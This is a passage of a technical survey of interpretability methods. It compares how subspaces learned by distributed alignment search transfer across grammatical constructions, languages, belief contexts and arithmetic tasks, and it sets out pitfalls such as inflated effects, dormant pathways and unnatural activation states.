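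Similar states in the residual stream can come from different attention heads. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, therefore patched individual components on the same seven constructions, which requires no training. In Pythia 1B, the same few middle-layer heads brought information to the verb in all seven, while a control task about capital cities showed a different pattern. They found no common mechanism across eight contexts that allow words like "any" and "ever", such as negations, questions and conditionals, even though linguists group these contexts together.

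Kumon and Yanaka also tracked the constructions during training. Scores for embedded questions were close to their final level by step 4,000, while scores for pseudo-clefts were still below theirs at step 10,000. Since both ended up with the same mechanism, this fits the idea that the model learns frequent constructions first. But when the researchers trained DAS on their own sentences, its scores fluctuated on vocabulary it had not seen, so the exact size of the DAS transfer may depend on the words in the templates.

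### The same test on a small training corpus

*Filling in the Mechanisms* repeats the filler-gap experiment on a model the size of GPT-2 small, trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 12. It compares direct questions, which are common, with topicalization, which is almost absent from speech to children. It reports the results as MAX ODDS scores.

| Trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
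|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

When applied to topicalization, directions learned from questions reached 63% of the score of topicalization's own directions. The reverse transfer, from topicalization to questions, reached 74% of the score of questions' own directions. The researchers had predicted better transfer from questions, which are common, to topicalization, which is rare, but they found the opposite throughout training on this corpus. The difference disappeared with further training. They suggest that the small model first develops a representation of questions that is too specific to transfer well.

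After one million words of training, even a subspace learned and tested on questions scored only about 0.8, and scores above 8 did not appear until about 50 million words. Matching the type of object again raised scores, by 0.67 on average. The four combinations included no control task, and the researchers acknowledge that punctuation could be a confounder, since a gap leads to a full stop or a question mark in both constructions.

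### Fifteen languages

In Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, the tasks differ in language instead of construction. The experiment covers three phenomena:

- number agreement, where "The men near the cabinet" continues with "are";
- the gender of a pronoun, where "Mary lied because" continues with "she";
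- embedded questions with a filler, as in the English study.

The researchers trained single directions on one language and tested them on the others, using four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. Not every language suits every phenomenon (Chinese, for example, doesn't mark number on verbs), so they used 12 languages for number, 13 for gender and 7 for fillers.

Changing the language also changes the answer words, so a direction that only made "are" more likely than "is" would not help with Italian "sono" and "è". This rules out one explanation that is possible in the English experiments. A direction that works in both languages could still do so by connecting words with their translations, without representing plurality as such.

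The study has three controls. The first, *random labels*, keeps the sentence but scores two unrelated words, such as "dog" and "give", to detect swaps that disturb the model's predictions in general. The second applies a direction for one phenomenon to the other two. A good direction should score low on both of these controls. The third replaces the answer words with new ones that mark the same distinction, such as "has" and "have" instead of "is" and "are". A direction for number should still work with the new words.

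Transfer between languages was significantly above the first two controls at every position in all four models. Results on the third control, which used new answer words, were more mixed. Directions for number also worked on the new words. For fillers, the scores were in the expected direction but, at most positions, not significantly above those for random labels. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to having only seven languages and to dividing by the scores within each language, which were high. They had no suitable alternative words for pronouns. The evidence for an abstract variable common to many languages is therefore strongest for grammatical number.

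Languages with similar grammar shared more. The researchers measured the distance between two languages by comparing lists of their syntactic features. An increase of one standard deviation in this distance lowered MAX ODDS by 0.32 to 1.04, and the effect was significant for every phenomenon and position. Belonging to the same language family predicted sharing less reliably, and it made no significant difference for fillers.

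Boguraev and colleagues found little sign of separate sources and sinks. Languages whose directions worked well in other languages also tended to be ones where other languages' directions worked well, with correlations of 0.70 for number, 0.89 for gender and 0.44 for fillers. They call such languages *hubs*, and these were usually the languages most similar to the rest of the sample. In the one model with public training data, the amount of text in a language predicted hub status for gender but not for number or fillers. Each of these correlations is based on 7 to 13 languages.

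Syntactic distance is hard to separate from other kinds of similarity, because languages with similar grammar also tend to have more related words and more tokens in common. Shared tokens can't fully explain the transfer, since it was above the controls even between languages written in different scripts.

### Beliefs, paintings and the past

Linguists largely agree on the small set of values that grammatical variables like number and the presence of a filler can take. It is less clear what a model should represent when a text gives the same object different properties in different contexts. Steele and colleagues used short texts in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, and the last sentence mentions the cup again. In other versions, the cup had the second colour in someone's belief, in a film, in the past or in a hypothetical situation. Formal semantics analyses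 these contexts differently, whereas the linguist Gilles Fauconnier's theory of *mental spaces* describes them all as results of one operation.

To see which view fits the model better, the researchers trained an eight-dimensional subspace at the last mention of the object on one kind of context, then applied it to the other kinds. A swap succeeded if the model's answer changed to the colour from the alternative context. On the kind of context used for training, swaps in the learned subspace always succeeded, while swaps in random subspaces of the same size succeeded in 28 to 38% of cases. The table shows the results for the other kinds, with ranges over three runs with different random seeds.

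| Model | Transfer index | Range of the index | Success rate on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.885 | 0.882–0.889 | 0.915–0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 | 0.81–0.85 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.79–0.84 |

Subspaces with four dimensions gave similar indices of 0.82 in Pythia, 0.79 in Qwen and 0.71 in Falcon3. Reducing them to two dimensions lowered the transfer in Qwen and Pythia but not in Falcon3. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others in all three models. A subspace trained on the past also succeeded on sentences about the future in 81 to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Those figures come from one seed per model.

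These eight-dimensional subspaces could simply hold the colour that the model is about to name, since the texts use only four colours and three dimensions are enough to tell them apart. Such a subspace would transfer between beliefs and paintings even if the model represented the two contexts in unrelated ways. Steele and colleagues tested for this with a source text about a painting in which the cup had a different colour from the one in the base text. After the swap, the model named the painting's colour in the base text, as expected if the subspace selects the context. The source's colour, which would be expected if the subspace holds the colour, appeared in at most 13% of cases. The test used Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters but covered only paintings, so the subspace could still hold the colour for other pairs of contexts in the transfer experiment.

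A companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), reports two tasks that share a subspace at one token position but not at another. The text says that Anna believes the cup is blue when it is really red, and the model has to answer a question about either her belief or reality. At the token that carries the relevant colour, a subspace trained on one question had 89 to 95% of its usual effect on the other. At the position of the question, the subspaces that select Anna's belief and those that select reality were nearly at right angles, and each had at most 30% of its usual effect on the other question. The researchers conclude that the model stores both colours in the same way and separates belief from reality when it chooses which colour to read.

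They also compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the model has to infer from what a character saw. In models without instruction training, subspaces trained on either kind kept 74 to 97% of their usual effect when applied to the other. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, transfer from stated to inferred beliefs fell to 47%, while transfer in the other direction remained at 89%. A modest overlap between the subspaces was enough for good transfer. Only about three of their eight dimensions overlapped, and those only partly, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.59. The mean squared cosine across all eight dimensions is about 0.12.

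How well a subspace transfers depends on the training pairs. In the earlier experiment, subspaces trained on beliefs and subspaces trained on the past transferred to each other. In nested contexts, where a text gave both what Alice believes now and what she used to believe, subspaces for selecting the past belief had no effect on questions about the present one, and vice versa. The results are compatible because the nested training pairs require DAS to find what distinguishes past from present belief, so the learned direction leaves out whatever the two have in common. Subspaces for the colour itself still transferred in nested contexts, at 0.90 against a floor of 0.03.

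### Reporting a colour and applying a rule to it

In the experiment described earlier, Steele and colleagues also tested transfer between two questions about the same fact. One asks for an object's colour, and the other asks who receives the object under a rule that groups blue with green and red with brown. The table gives the success rates for both models.

| Model | Subspace trained on | Colour changes | Recipient changes |
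|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Recipient | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Falcon3-3B | Colour | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Falcon3-3B | Recipient | 0.29 | 1.00 |

All four Qwen cells use a single seed and 240 test items. Steele and colleagues use Falcon3 for replication. Pythia could not apply the rule, so it provides no evidence either way.

The 0.00 is the most surprising score. If the colour subspace held the value that the model uses for the rule, changing it from blue to red should have changed the recipient. The site can affect the recipient, because changing the other subspace there changed the recipient every time. A low score in the opposite direction, such as 0.32, is easier to explain. A subspace that determines the recipient only needs to distinguish two groups of colours, so it may not specify which colour the model should name.

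The two subspaces were far from parallel, with mean cosines of 0.11 in Qwen and 0.17 in Falcon3. Steele and colleagues suggest that the model reads the colour from the text again for each purpose, through different features. But in Falcon3, the colour subspace changed the recipient about half the time. They intervened at layer 13 of 22 in Falcon3 and layer 34 of 36 in Qwen, so a common value may have already split by layer 34 in Qwen. Two models are too few to tell, and testing several layers of the same model would be more informative.

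### Arithmetic in two languages

A researcher can also remove the subspace learned on one task and see whether the model can still do another. This tests whether the second task depends on those directions, but not whether they hold the same values in both tasks. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, did this with small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic in two artificial languages. Each transformer had one layer and a residual stream of 128 dimensions, and it processed both languages, which had no tokens in common. The task was addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 112 + 3 is 2.

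They did not use DAS. For each language, they averaged the network's states over all sums with the same answer, which gave 113 average vectors, and took the eight directions along which these varied most. With these directions from the other language as the columns of $B$, and the tested language's average state $\mu$, they replaced each state $x$ with

$$x - B B^\top (x - \mu).$$

Removing a subspace replaces the state's component in that subspace with its average and leaves the rest unchanged. Doing this to the final state lowered accuracy on new sums by an average of 98.9 percentage points across 20 models. Using the same language's answer subspace from a separately trained model instead lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. So the effect depends on directions that the two languages share within one network, and removing eight directions that another network uses for addition does not reproduce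 it.

The model represented the number 7 differently in the two languages. The average cosine between the vectors for the same answer in the two languages was 0.015. When the researchers read a state from one language with the output words of the other, they got the right number 1.1% of the time, close to the chance level of 0.9%. The two subspaces nearly coincided, but the numbers were arranged differently inside them. The mean cosine between the subspaces' principal directions was 0.944, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces.

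Nothing in the training data prevents this. If one doubles every number, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, which is also correct, and the same holds for all other sums modulo 113. Someone who knew all the sums in both languages could therefore not tell whether a word in the second language means 7 or 14. Riemenschneider and Frank count 12,656 ways of relabelling the numbers that keep every sum correct. They then trained models on further operations that rule some of these out:

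| Training | Relabellings left | Cosine for the same answer | Read correctly in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 12,656 | 0.015 | 1.1% |
| Addition and subtraction | 112 | 0.039 | 1.2% |
| Addition and "which is larger?" | 1 | 0.843 | 12.5% |

Adding subtraction makes zero recognisable, since any number minus itself is zero. The models then aligned zero (cosine 0.79) but hardly any other number. Adding a second copy of the addition task changed almost nothing, so the effect came from the kind of operation rather than from extra training.

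The addition-only models seem to be a real example of a shared code without a portable value. Swapping the other language's subspace between two runs in the same language would probably change the answer as predicted, because that subspace holds nearly all the information about the answer. Copying the value from a run in one language into a run in the other should usually give a wrong number. Riemenschneider and Frank did not try either intervention, so both predictions are inferences from the removal and reading tests.

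In Gemma, by contrast, the subspaces themselves pointed in partly different directions for numbers in text and numbers in images. Juan and colleagues report that a fitted rotation without the change of scale recovered 72% of the effect, so both the rotation and the change of scale mattered.

### The designs compared

These studies use different baselines. The grammar studies use unrelated tasks to test whether a direction is specific to the variable. The study of discourse contexts uses random subspaces to measure how often a swap succeeds when the subspace isn't learned. A subspace could pass either test and fail the other, and few of the experiments include both. The studies also report scores on different scales, so an ODDS of 10.83 and a success rate of 0.85 can't be compared directly.

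| Study | In common | What differed | Floor or control | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boguraev and colleagues, English | Presence of a filler | Construction | Agreement; same answer words | 11.55 ODDS at the verb | 10.83 on new constructions |
| *Filling in the Mechanisms* | Presence of a filler | Question or topicalization | No control task | 10.56 and 9.79 ODDS | 7.82 and 6.21 |
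| Boguraev and colleagues, fifteen languages | Number, gender or filler | Language | Unrelated words; other phenomena | Same language | Above both controls; weaker for fillers with new answer words |
| Steele and colleagues, contexts | Choice of the alternative colour | Kind of context | Random subspace, 0.28–0.38 | 1.00 | Transfer index 0.71–0.885 |
| Steele and colleagues, beliefs | Believed colour | Stated or inferred | Random subspace, 0 | 1.00 | 0.74–0.97 without instruction training |
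| Steele and colleagues, rule | Colour of the object | Naming it or applying a rule | No change in the answer | 1.00 | 0.00 and 0.32 in Qwen; 0.49 and 0.29 in Falcon3 |
| Riemenschneider and Frank | Addition | Words for the numbers | Subspace from another model, drop of 0.001 | Loss of all accuracy | Drop of 0.989 |

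## When a learned subspace produces effects the network does not

Swapping a subspace found by DAS often changes the output more than copying the whole vector at the same site, even though the whole vector includes the subspace. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks, DAS's published scores are typically two to three times those of whole-state patching. The subspace may isolate the variable from distracting information, or training may have found a change to the state that moves the output further than anything the network does by itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) tested both explanations in *Whose Effect Is It?* and found that most of the difference comes from the training objective.

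### Why a part can exceed the whole

They measure an intervention by how much it changes $z$, the log odds of the source run's answer over the base run's answer. This is the same quantity as the ODDS score in the filler-gap studies. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the two states, and let $w$ be the gradient of $z$ at the midpoint between them. To first order, adding a vector $v$ to the base state changes $z$ by $w^\top v$. Swapping the subspace $P$ adds $PP^\top\Delta$, and swapping everything at right angles to it adds the remainder of $\Delta$. The two effects add up to the effect of copying the whole vector:

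$$w^\top PP^\top\Delta + w^\top(I - PP^\top)\Delta = w^\top\Delta.$$

If the first term is larger than the total, the second must be negative.

The second term can be negative even when the rest of the vector holds no information against the variable. Suppose the two runs differ only in the first of two coordinates, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$, while $z$ depends equally on both, so $w = (1, 1)$. Copying the whole vector raises $z$ by 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$, which is about (0.92, 0.38), adds (0.85, 0.35) to the state and raises $z$ by 1.21. This raises the second coordinate by 0.35, although it is the same in both runs. Swapping the perpendicular direction as well would return the second coordinate to its original value and change $z$ by −0.21, so the negative term comes from undoing a change that the first swap introduced.

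When $z$ is most sensitive to the same direction for every pair of inputs, the largest effect that a single direction can have, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between that direction and the average change of the state. At 45 degrees the factor is 1.21, as in the example. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the network's final state, which gives a factor of 3.3.

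### Changing only the objective

One of their examples is a film review that Qwen2.5-0.5B has to complete with "great" or "terrible". The network computes the next word from the final state above the last token, so copying that whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. They call this total effect $T$. DAS learned a direction with an average effect of 2.98 $T$, so to first order the other 895 dimensions must contribute about −2.0 $T$.

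The usual cross-entropy objective encourages a learned subspace to produce larger effects than the network does. The loss reaches its minimum only when the source's answer has probability 1, even if the network gives that answer a much lower probability when it reads the source input. Below that, a larger effect nearly always lowers the loss.

Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the measurement on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, some single direction could have an effect larger than $T$, and DAS with cross-entropy found one that did in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model. When they trained from the same starting directions with a squared error that penalises any distance from $T$, the effects differed from $T$ by a median of 3.0%.

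They also tested *concept DAS*, which Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026 for steering models. It uses the same swap as DAS but trains it to reproduce the source run's whole distribution over next words. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. If the source run gives "terrible" a probability of 0.4, concept DAS trains the swap to produce 0.4, whereas training with cross-entropy pushes the probability toward 1. At the final state, the median effect of concept DAS ranged from 0.91 to 1.06 $T$ across models.

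Neither alternative removes the problem in earlier layers. The state above one word usually carries only part of the total effect, but both objectives still train the swap to produce the source run's full output. In maps of six small models, cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, with a median excess of 0.11 $T$ over all sites. Training with squared error toward $T$ gave an excess of 0.09 $T$. When the researchers instead trained toward the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, still with squared error, the learned effect stayed close to that target.

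Keeping all later attention patterns as they were in the base run removed more than half of the excess in these maps. In the film review, copying the whole state above "cherished" at layer 10 had an effect of 0.09 $T$, while swapping only the learned direction had an effect of 0.86 $T$. With attention fixed, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09 $T$. This swap had made the last token attend to "cherished" more than it does when the model runs normally on either input.

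At 4,630 sites, patching the whole state had no clear positive effect, even when the researchers allowed for interactions with another part of the sentence. Cross-entropy DAS had a clear positive effect at 4,300 of these sites, and concept DAS at 3,720. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 $T$ for cross-entropy, but a tenth were larger than 0.43 $T$.

### What accuracy hides, and a check

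IIA depends only on which answer ranks highest, so it can hide an excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared accuracies in the 1,103 cases where cross-entropy DAS exceeded $T$ at the final state. In 317 of them, DAS and whole-state patching both changed every answer as predicted, so the two methods had the same accuracy.

IIA can also be inflated. In 555 of the 1,103 cases, DAS had significantly higher accuracy than whole-state patching. The gap was wider in earlier layers, where the median accuracy at sites where DAS exceeded whole-state patching was 0.33 for DAS and 0.16 for patching.

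They recommend three steps for any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same site. Measure also how much the site adds when the experimenter copies another region of the same layer with it, and use the larger effect as the reference.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference, and do not treat any excess as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

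They also recommend repeating the swap with attention held fixed. For the film review, this gives the following results, as multiples of $T$:

| Site | Whole-state reference | DAS | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
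| Final state | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

The excess at the final state remains with attention fixed, because no attention heads follow it.

An experiment's conclusion can still hold when swapping the learned subspace has a larger effect than swapping the whole state. CausalGym used DAS to infer how information about words like "no" travels through Pythia-1b, and the path it described also appears in the whole-state results. Its ranking of methods is more doubtful. CausalGym's code mixes up the base and source positions in 19 of its tasks. On the other ten, DAS scored above whole-state patching in all 90 published results, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. DAS is trained on the effect of the swap and the other methods are not, so its training objective may explain much of its lead.

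### Dormant pathways

The check compares only the sizes of effects. A direction can match the whole-state effect exactly and still work through a route that the network never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that outputs its input $x$ unchanged. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3.$$

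The first unit holds the number but is disconnected from the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but has the same value, 0, for every input. The third holds the number and carries it to the output.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the predicted answer, but the third unit is still 1. The difference between the inputs in the disconnected first unit has activated the dormant second unit. Copying both of these units in full from the source would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

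Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small on the name task, where the answer is the name that appears only once. The inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, and the mover heads are in later layers. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little, but DAS found a direction for the position of the repeated name in the space of its 3,072 hidden units. At least 2,304 dimensions of that space are disconnected, because the MLP's output has only 768 entries.

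The table shows how much each swap reduced the score gap between the right and the wrong name. A reduction of 100% closes the gap on average.

| Part swapped | Reduction of the gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden vector of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
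| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the mover heads do not read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual-stream direction is faithful to the network's computation and the MLP direction is an "interpretability illusion". They could still find similar MLP directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, and they expect one in almost any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the MLP contains two real signals that cancel out, because it would be surprising if all those MLPs did.

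Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They interpret an IIA of about 4% in the MLP to mean that DAS found nothing there, especially since it reached 70% in the residual stream in their own experiment. The gap between the right and wrong names can also shrink a lot without changing the answer. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the rest, the gap halves but the right name is still more likely. Makelov and colleagues consider a reduction of this size important because several such components together could change the answer.

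Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, for training each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, and the experiment does not show that it works for other facts.

Their main argument is that inputs naturally change the state along directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that really carries a variable will often have a disconnected part. In the toy network, even the third unit fails the test of removing this part. Its remaining direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

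However, this result depends on leaving the remaining vector at a length of 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, as in an ordinary subspace swap, makes the output 5 again. The same is true of the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, so the rescaled test cannot distinguish the two directions in such a small network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange the two directions' roles. Their case is stronger in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's units with the residual stream.

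They recommend running DAS on the residual stream, where most of the cross-task experiments intervened. This offers less protection at the position of a single word in the middle of a sentence, because information can still reach the answer through other positions. The sites where Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a learned subspace had an effect but the whole state did not were all in the residual stream.

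### States that no input produces

The swap in the toy network produced the state (3, 2, 1), which cannot occur naturally because the second unit is always 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines how common such states are. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. The researchers prove that some swaps will produce states outside the natural region unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates. In language models, they found that Boundless DAS and two other common methods all produced states that differed measurably from natural ones.

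The difference is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it, but it can activate parts of the network that no natural input activates. In the researchers' example, a network chooses between classes A and B, and answers A if the sum of three units is positive. Each unit outputs 0 when its input is negative. The third unit receives $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$, which is never positive for a natural input.

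An experimenter tries to turn a B state into an A state by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The B state (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs A, as predicted. But the whole score of 0.5 comes from the third unit, which is inactive for every natural A state. The experiment therefore appears to confirm the hypothesis even though it doesn't use the network's normal way of recognising A.

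In an extended version with a third class, C, the same edited state leads to A in some contexts and to C in others, including contexts that would not naturally produce C. A swap can therefore pass every test on one set of prompts and fail on another. This is a particular concern for cross-task tests.

As a remedy, the researchers add a second term to the DAS objective, the *counterfactual latent loss*. For each swap, they average natural states that already have the variable values which the swapped state should have. With $h^*$ as this average and $\hat h$ as the state after the swap, the term is

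$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert\hat h - h^*\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h^*).$$

This term penalises swaps that move the state far from $h^*$ or point it in a different direction. On the price-comparison task from the Alpaca study, giving it a small weight brought the states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

The researchers also tried a version that applies only to the variables' subspaces, on simulated activations with ten classes. It reduced the distance between swapped and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99. When they learned the subspaces on one group of classes and tested them on another, this version gave higher IIA than the ordinary DAS objective. Differences in distance accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes. These results are encouraging for transfer experiments, but the evidence for better transfer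 comes only from simulated data.

A swap can activate a hidden pathway even when it keeps the state close to natural ones, as the researchers acknowledge. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that swapping along one direction never moves the state further than copying the whole vector does. Checking the size of the change is therefore not enough to rule out a hidden pathway.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

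DAS rotates the activation before it swaps coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require a rotation. One could apply any invertible map $\varphi$ to the base and source vectors, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and return to the original space with $\varphi^{-1}$. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on $\varphi$, every high-level model that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

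- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network's layers have enough room, in the right order, for the high-level variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why this works. Each state identifies the input that produced it, so a sufficiently complex map can compute what the answer should be after a swap, and its inverse can return a state that produces that answer. In effect, the map carries out the high-level model's computation, regardless of what the network itself does.

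Sutter and colleagues tested this on the name task, using an invertible neural network as the map and Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map reached near-perfect IIA at every stage of the model's training, including before the first step. The researchers could also align the high-level model with the two smallest models, which never learned the task, so even the last assumption is unnecessary in practice.

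Restricting the map to rotations prevents much of this. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of rotations increased along with the model's performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training. The restriction also affects where variables seem to be. In the small network that compares two pairs of objects, IIA fell in the later layers with rotations but not with non-linear maps.

But rotations do not solve the problem completely. Sutter and colleagues report that their IIA sometimes exceeded the network's own accuracy, so a rotation may also learn part of the task. Inflation can also occur with only a single linear direction. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, as it may with the carried 1 in addition, a rotation can miss it. The researchers know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

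The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but an experimenter may not be able to learn it from limited examples, and it may not work on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map reached only a low IIA. Testing such maps on new prompts with familiar names is therefore not enough. Rotations need similar tests, as the random-network control in the Alpaca study showed.

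## What a successful transfer shows

Suppose a subspace learned on Ana's language question passes the shared-code test on her continent question, so that a source story with Cairo turns "Europe" into "Africa". The natural conclusion is that the model uses one code for where Ana lives in both tasks. Four premises support it:

1. The swap changes the test task's answer to the exact value that the high-level model predicts, far more often than swapping a random subspace does.
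2. The effect is no larger than the effect of copying the whole state at the same site in the test task.
3. Shared answer words, or a common direction that controls the output, do not explain the result.
4. Overlap between the words in the prompts, or between words and their translations, does not explain it either.

The argument is not a proof. Each premise excludes one rival explanation, and a rival that nobody has thought of could still be true.

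### The right answer, by a route the network uses

A swap can disrupt the base run's answer without transferring a new value. If the task has only two plausible answers, the model may then give the other one, which looks like a successful transfer. In one test by Steele and colleagues, where a cup had one colour in reality and another in a painting, swapping just one random direction in Qwen2.5-3B produced the painting's colour in 58% of cases. Such false successes are rarer in tasks with many possible answers, because a disrupted run would have to produce "Africa" by chance rather than any other continent.

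Outperforming random directions doesn't show that a direction is specific to its task, because directions learned on an unrelated task may also work. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to an activation to change the output. In Qwen, a vector for a different task had an effect of 0.67, compared with 0.54 for the task's own vector and 0.18 for a random direction of the same length. In Llama, the other task's vector had almost no effect.

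The comparison with whole-state patching guards against directions that act through a dormant pathway or exaggerate what the site does. Transfer alone does not rule out such directions, because both tasks use the same weights. If a learned direction activates a dormant unit during the language question, it may activate the same unit during the continent question.

The whole-state effect used as a reference has to come from the test task. Suppose that copying the whole state changes the log odds by 5 in the language question (the training task) but by only 0.3 in the continent question (the test task), which at this layer gets its information from another position. If a transferred subspace changes the log odds by 3 in the continent question, it has ten times the effect that the site normally has on the continent answer. Comparing it with the training task's whole-state effect would give 60%,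 which would look like good transfer.

If swapping the subspace has a larger effect than swapping the whole state, the tasks may still share a code, because the training objective may have enlarged a real effect. Researchers can retrain the subspace to match the whole-state effect on its training task, as Tanyel and Ayvaz did within single tasks, and then test whether it still transfers.

### Two tasks answered "yes" or "no"

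A subspace can satisfy the first two premises even when the tasks share nothing but their answer words. For example, suppose a network answers two questions, "Is the price within the bounds?" and "Is the sentence grammatical?", and its state has three entries. The variable $p$ is 1 if the price is within the bounds and −1 if not, and $g$ is 1 if the sentence is grammatical and −1 if not.

| Question | State at layer 10 | State at layer 20 |
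|---|---|---|
| Price | $(p, 0, 0)$ | $(p, 0, p)$ |
| Grammar | $(0, g, 0)$ | $(0, g, g)$ |

Between the two layers, the network adds the first two entries and writes the sum into the third. It answers "yes" if the third entry is positive.

At layer 20, DAS trained on the price question can find the third axis. Swapping the value along that axis between two grammar runs changes the answer as predicted every time, and the effect is exactly as large as that of copying the whole state. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, swapping along a random direction would have almost no effect, so the transfer index would be close to 1. Copying the value from a price run into a grammar run would also work, because a "yes" from one question produces a "yes" to the other.

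At layer 10, DAS trained on price finds the first axis. The entry along that axis is 0 in every grammar run, so swapping it between grammar runs changes nothing. The network processes price and grammar separately and shares only the last step, outputting a verdict.

Real models also have such an output direction. The difference between the "yes" and "no" scores depends on the state just before the output in nearly the same way, whatever the question. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, in tasks with two possible answers, the directions that most affect this difference are almost identical for any two inputs.

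*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes a real intervention that misled in this way. Yuan and Vlachos asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model never recognised a contradiction, even between "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice". They computed a steering vector from the difference between the model's average states on successes and on failures. Adding it at layer 13 of 16 raised accuracy on the contradictions from 0 to 100%.

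The vector also worked on two different kinds of contradiction, but this doesn't show that it carries a general variable for whether two statements conflict. When Yuan and Vlachos added it to problems where the second statement does follow from the first, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 problems in a sample of 500. Directly raising the score of the answer word "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as the vector on the original task and on three other reasoning benchmarks. The vector had its full effect when they added it only at the answer word, and none when they added it only during the preceding reasoning.

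They added a vector instead of swapping a subspace, but DAS is open to the same error when the variable and the answer word always change together. Several controls can expose it:

- **Different answer words.** If the training task uses "yes" and "no" and the test task uses "cat" and "dog", a direction that only raises "yes" over "no" should not transfer. The words have to differ between the tasks. Yuan and Vlachos also tried the labels "A" and "B", and their vector simply aligned with the new labels.
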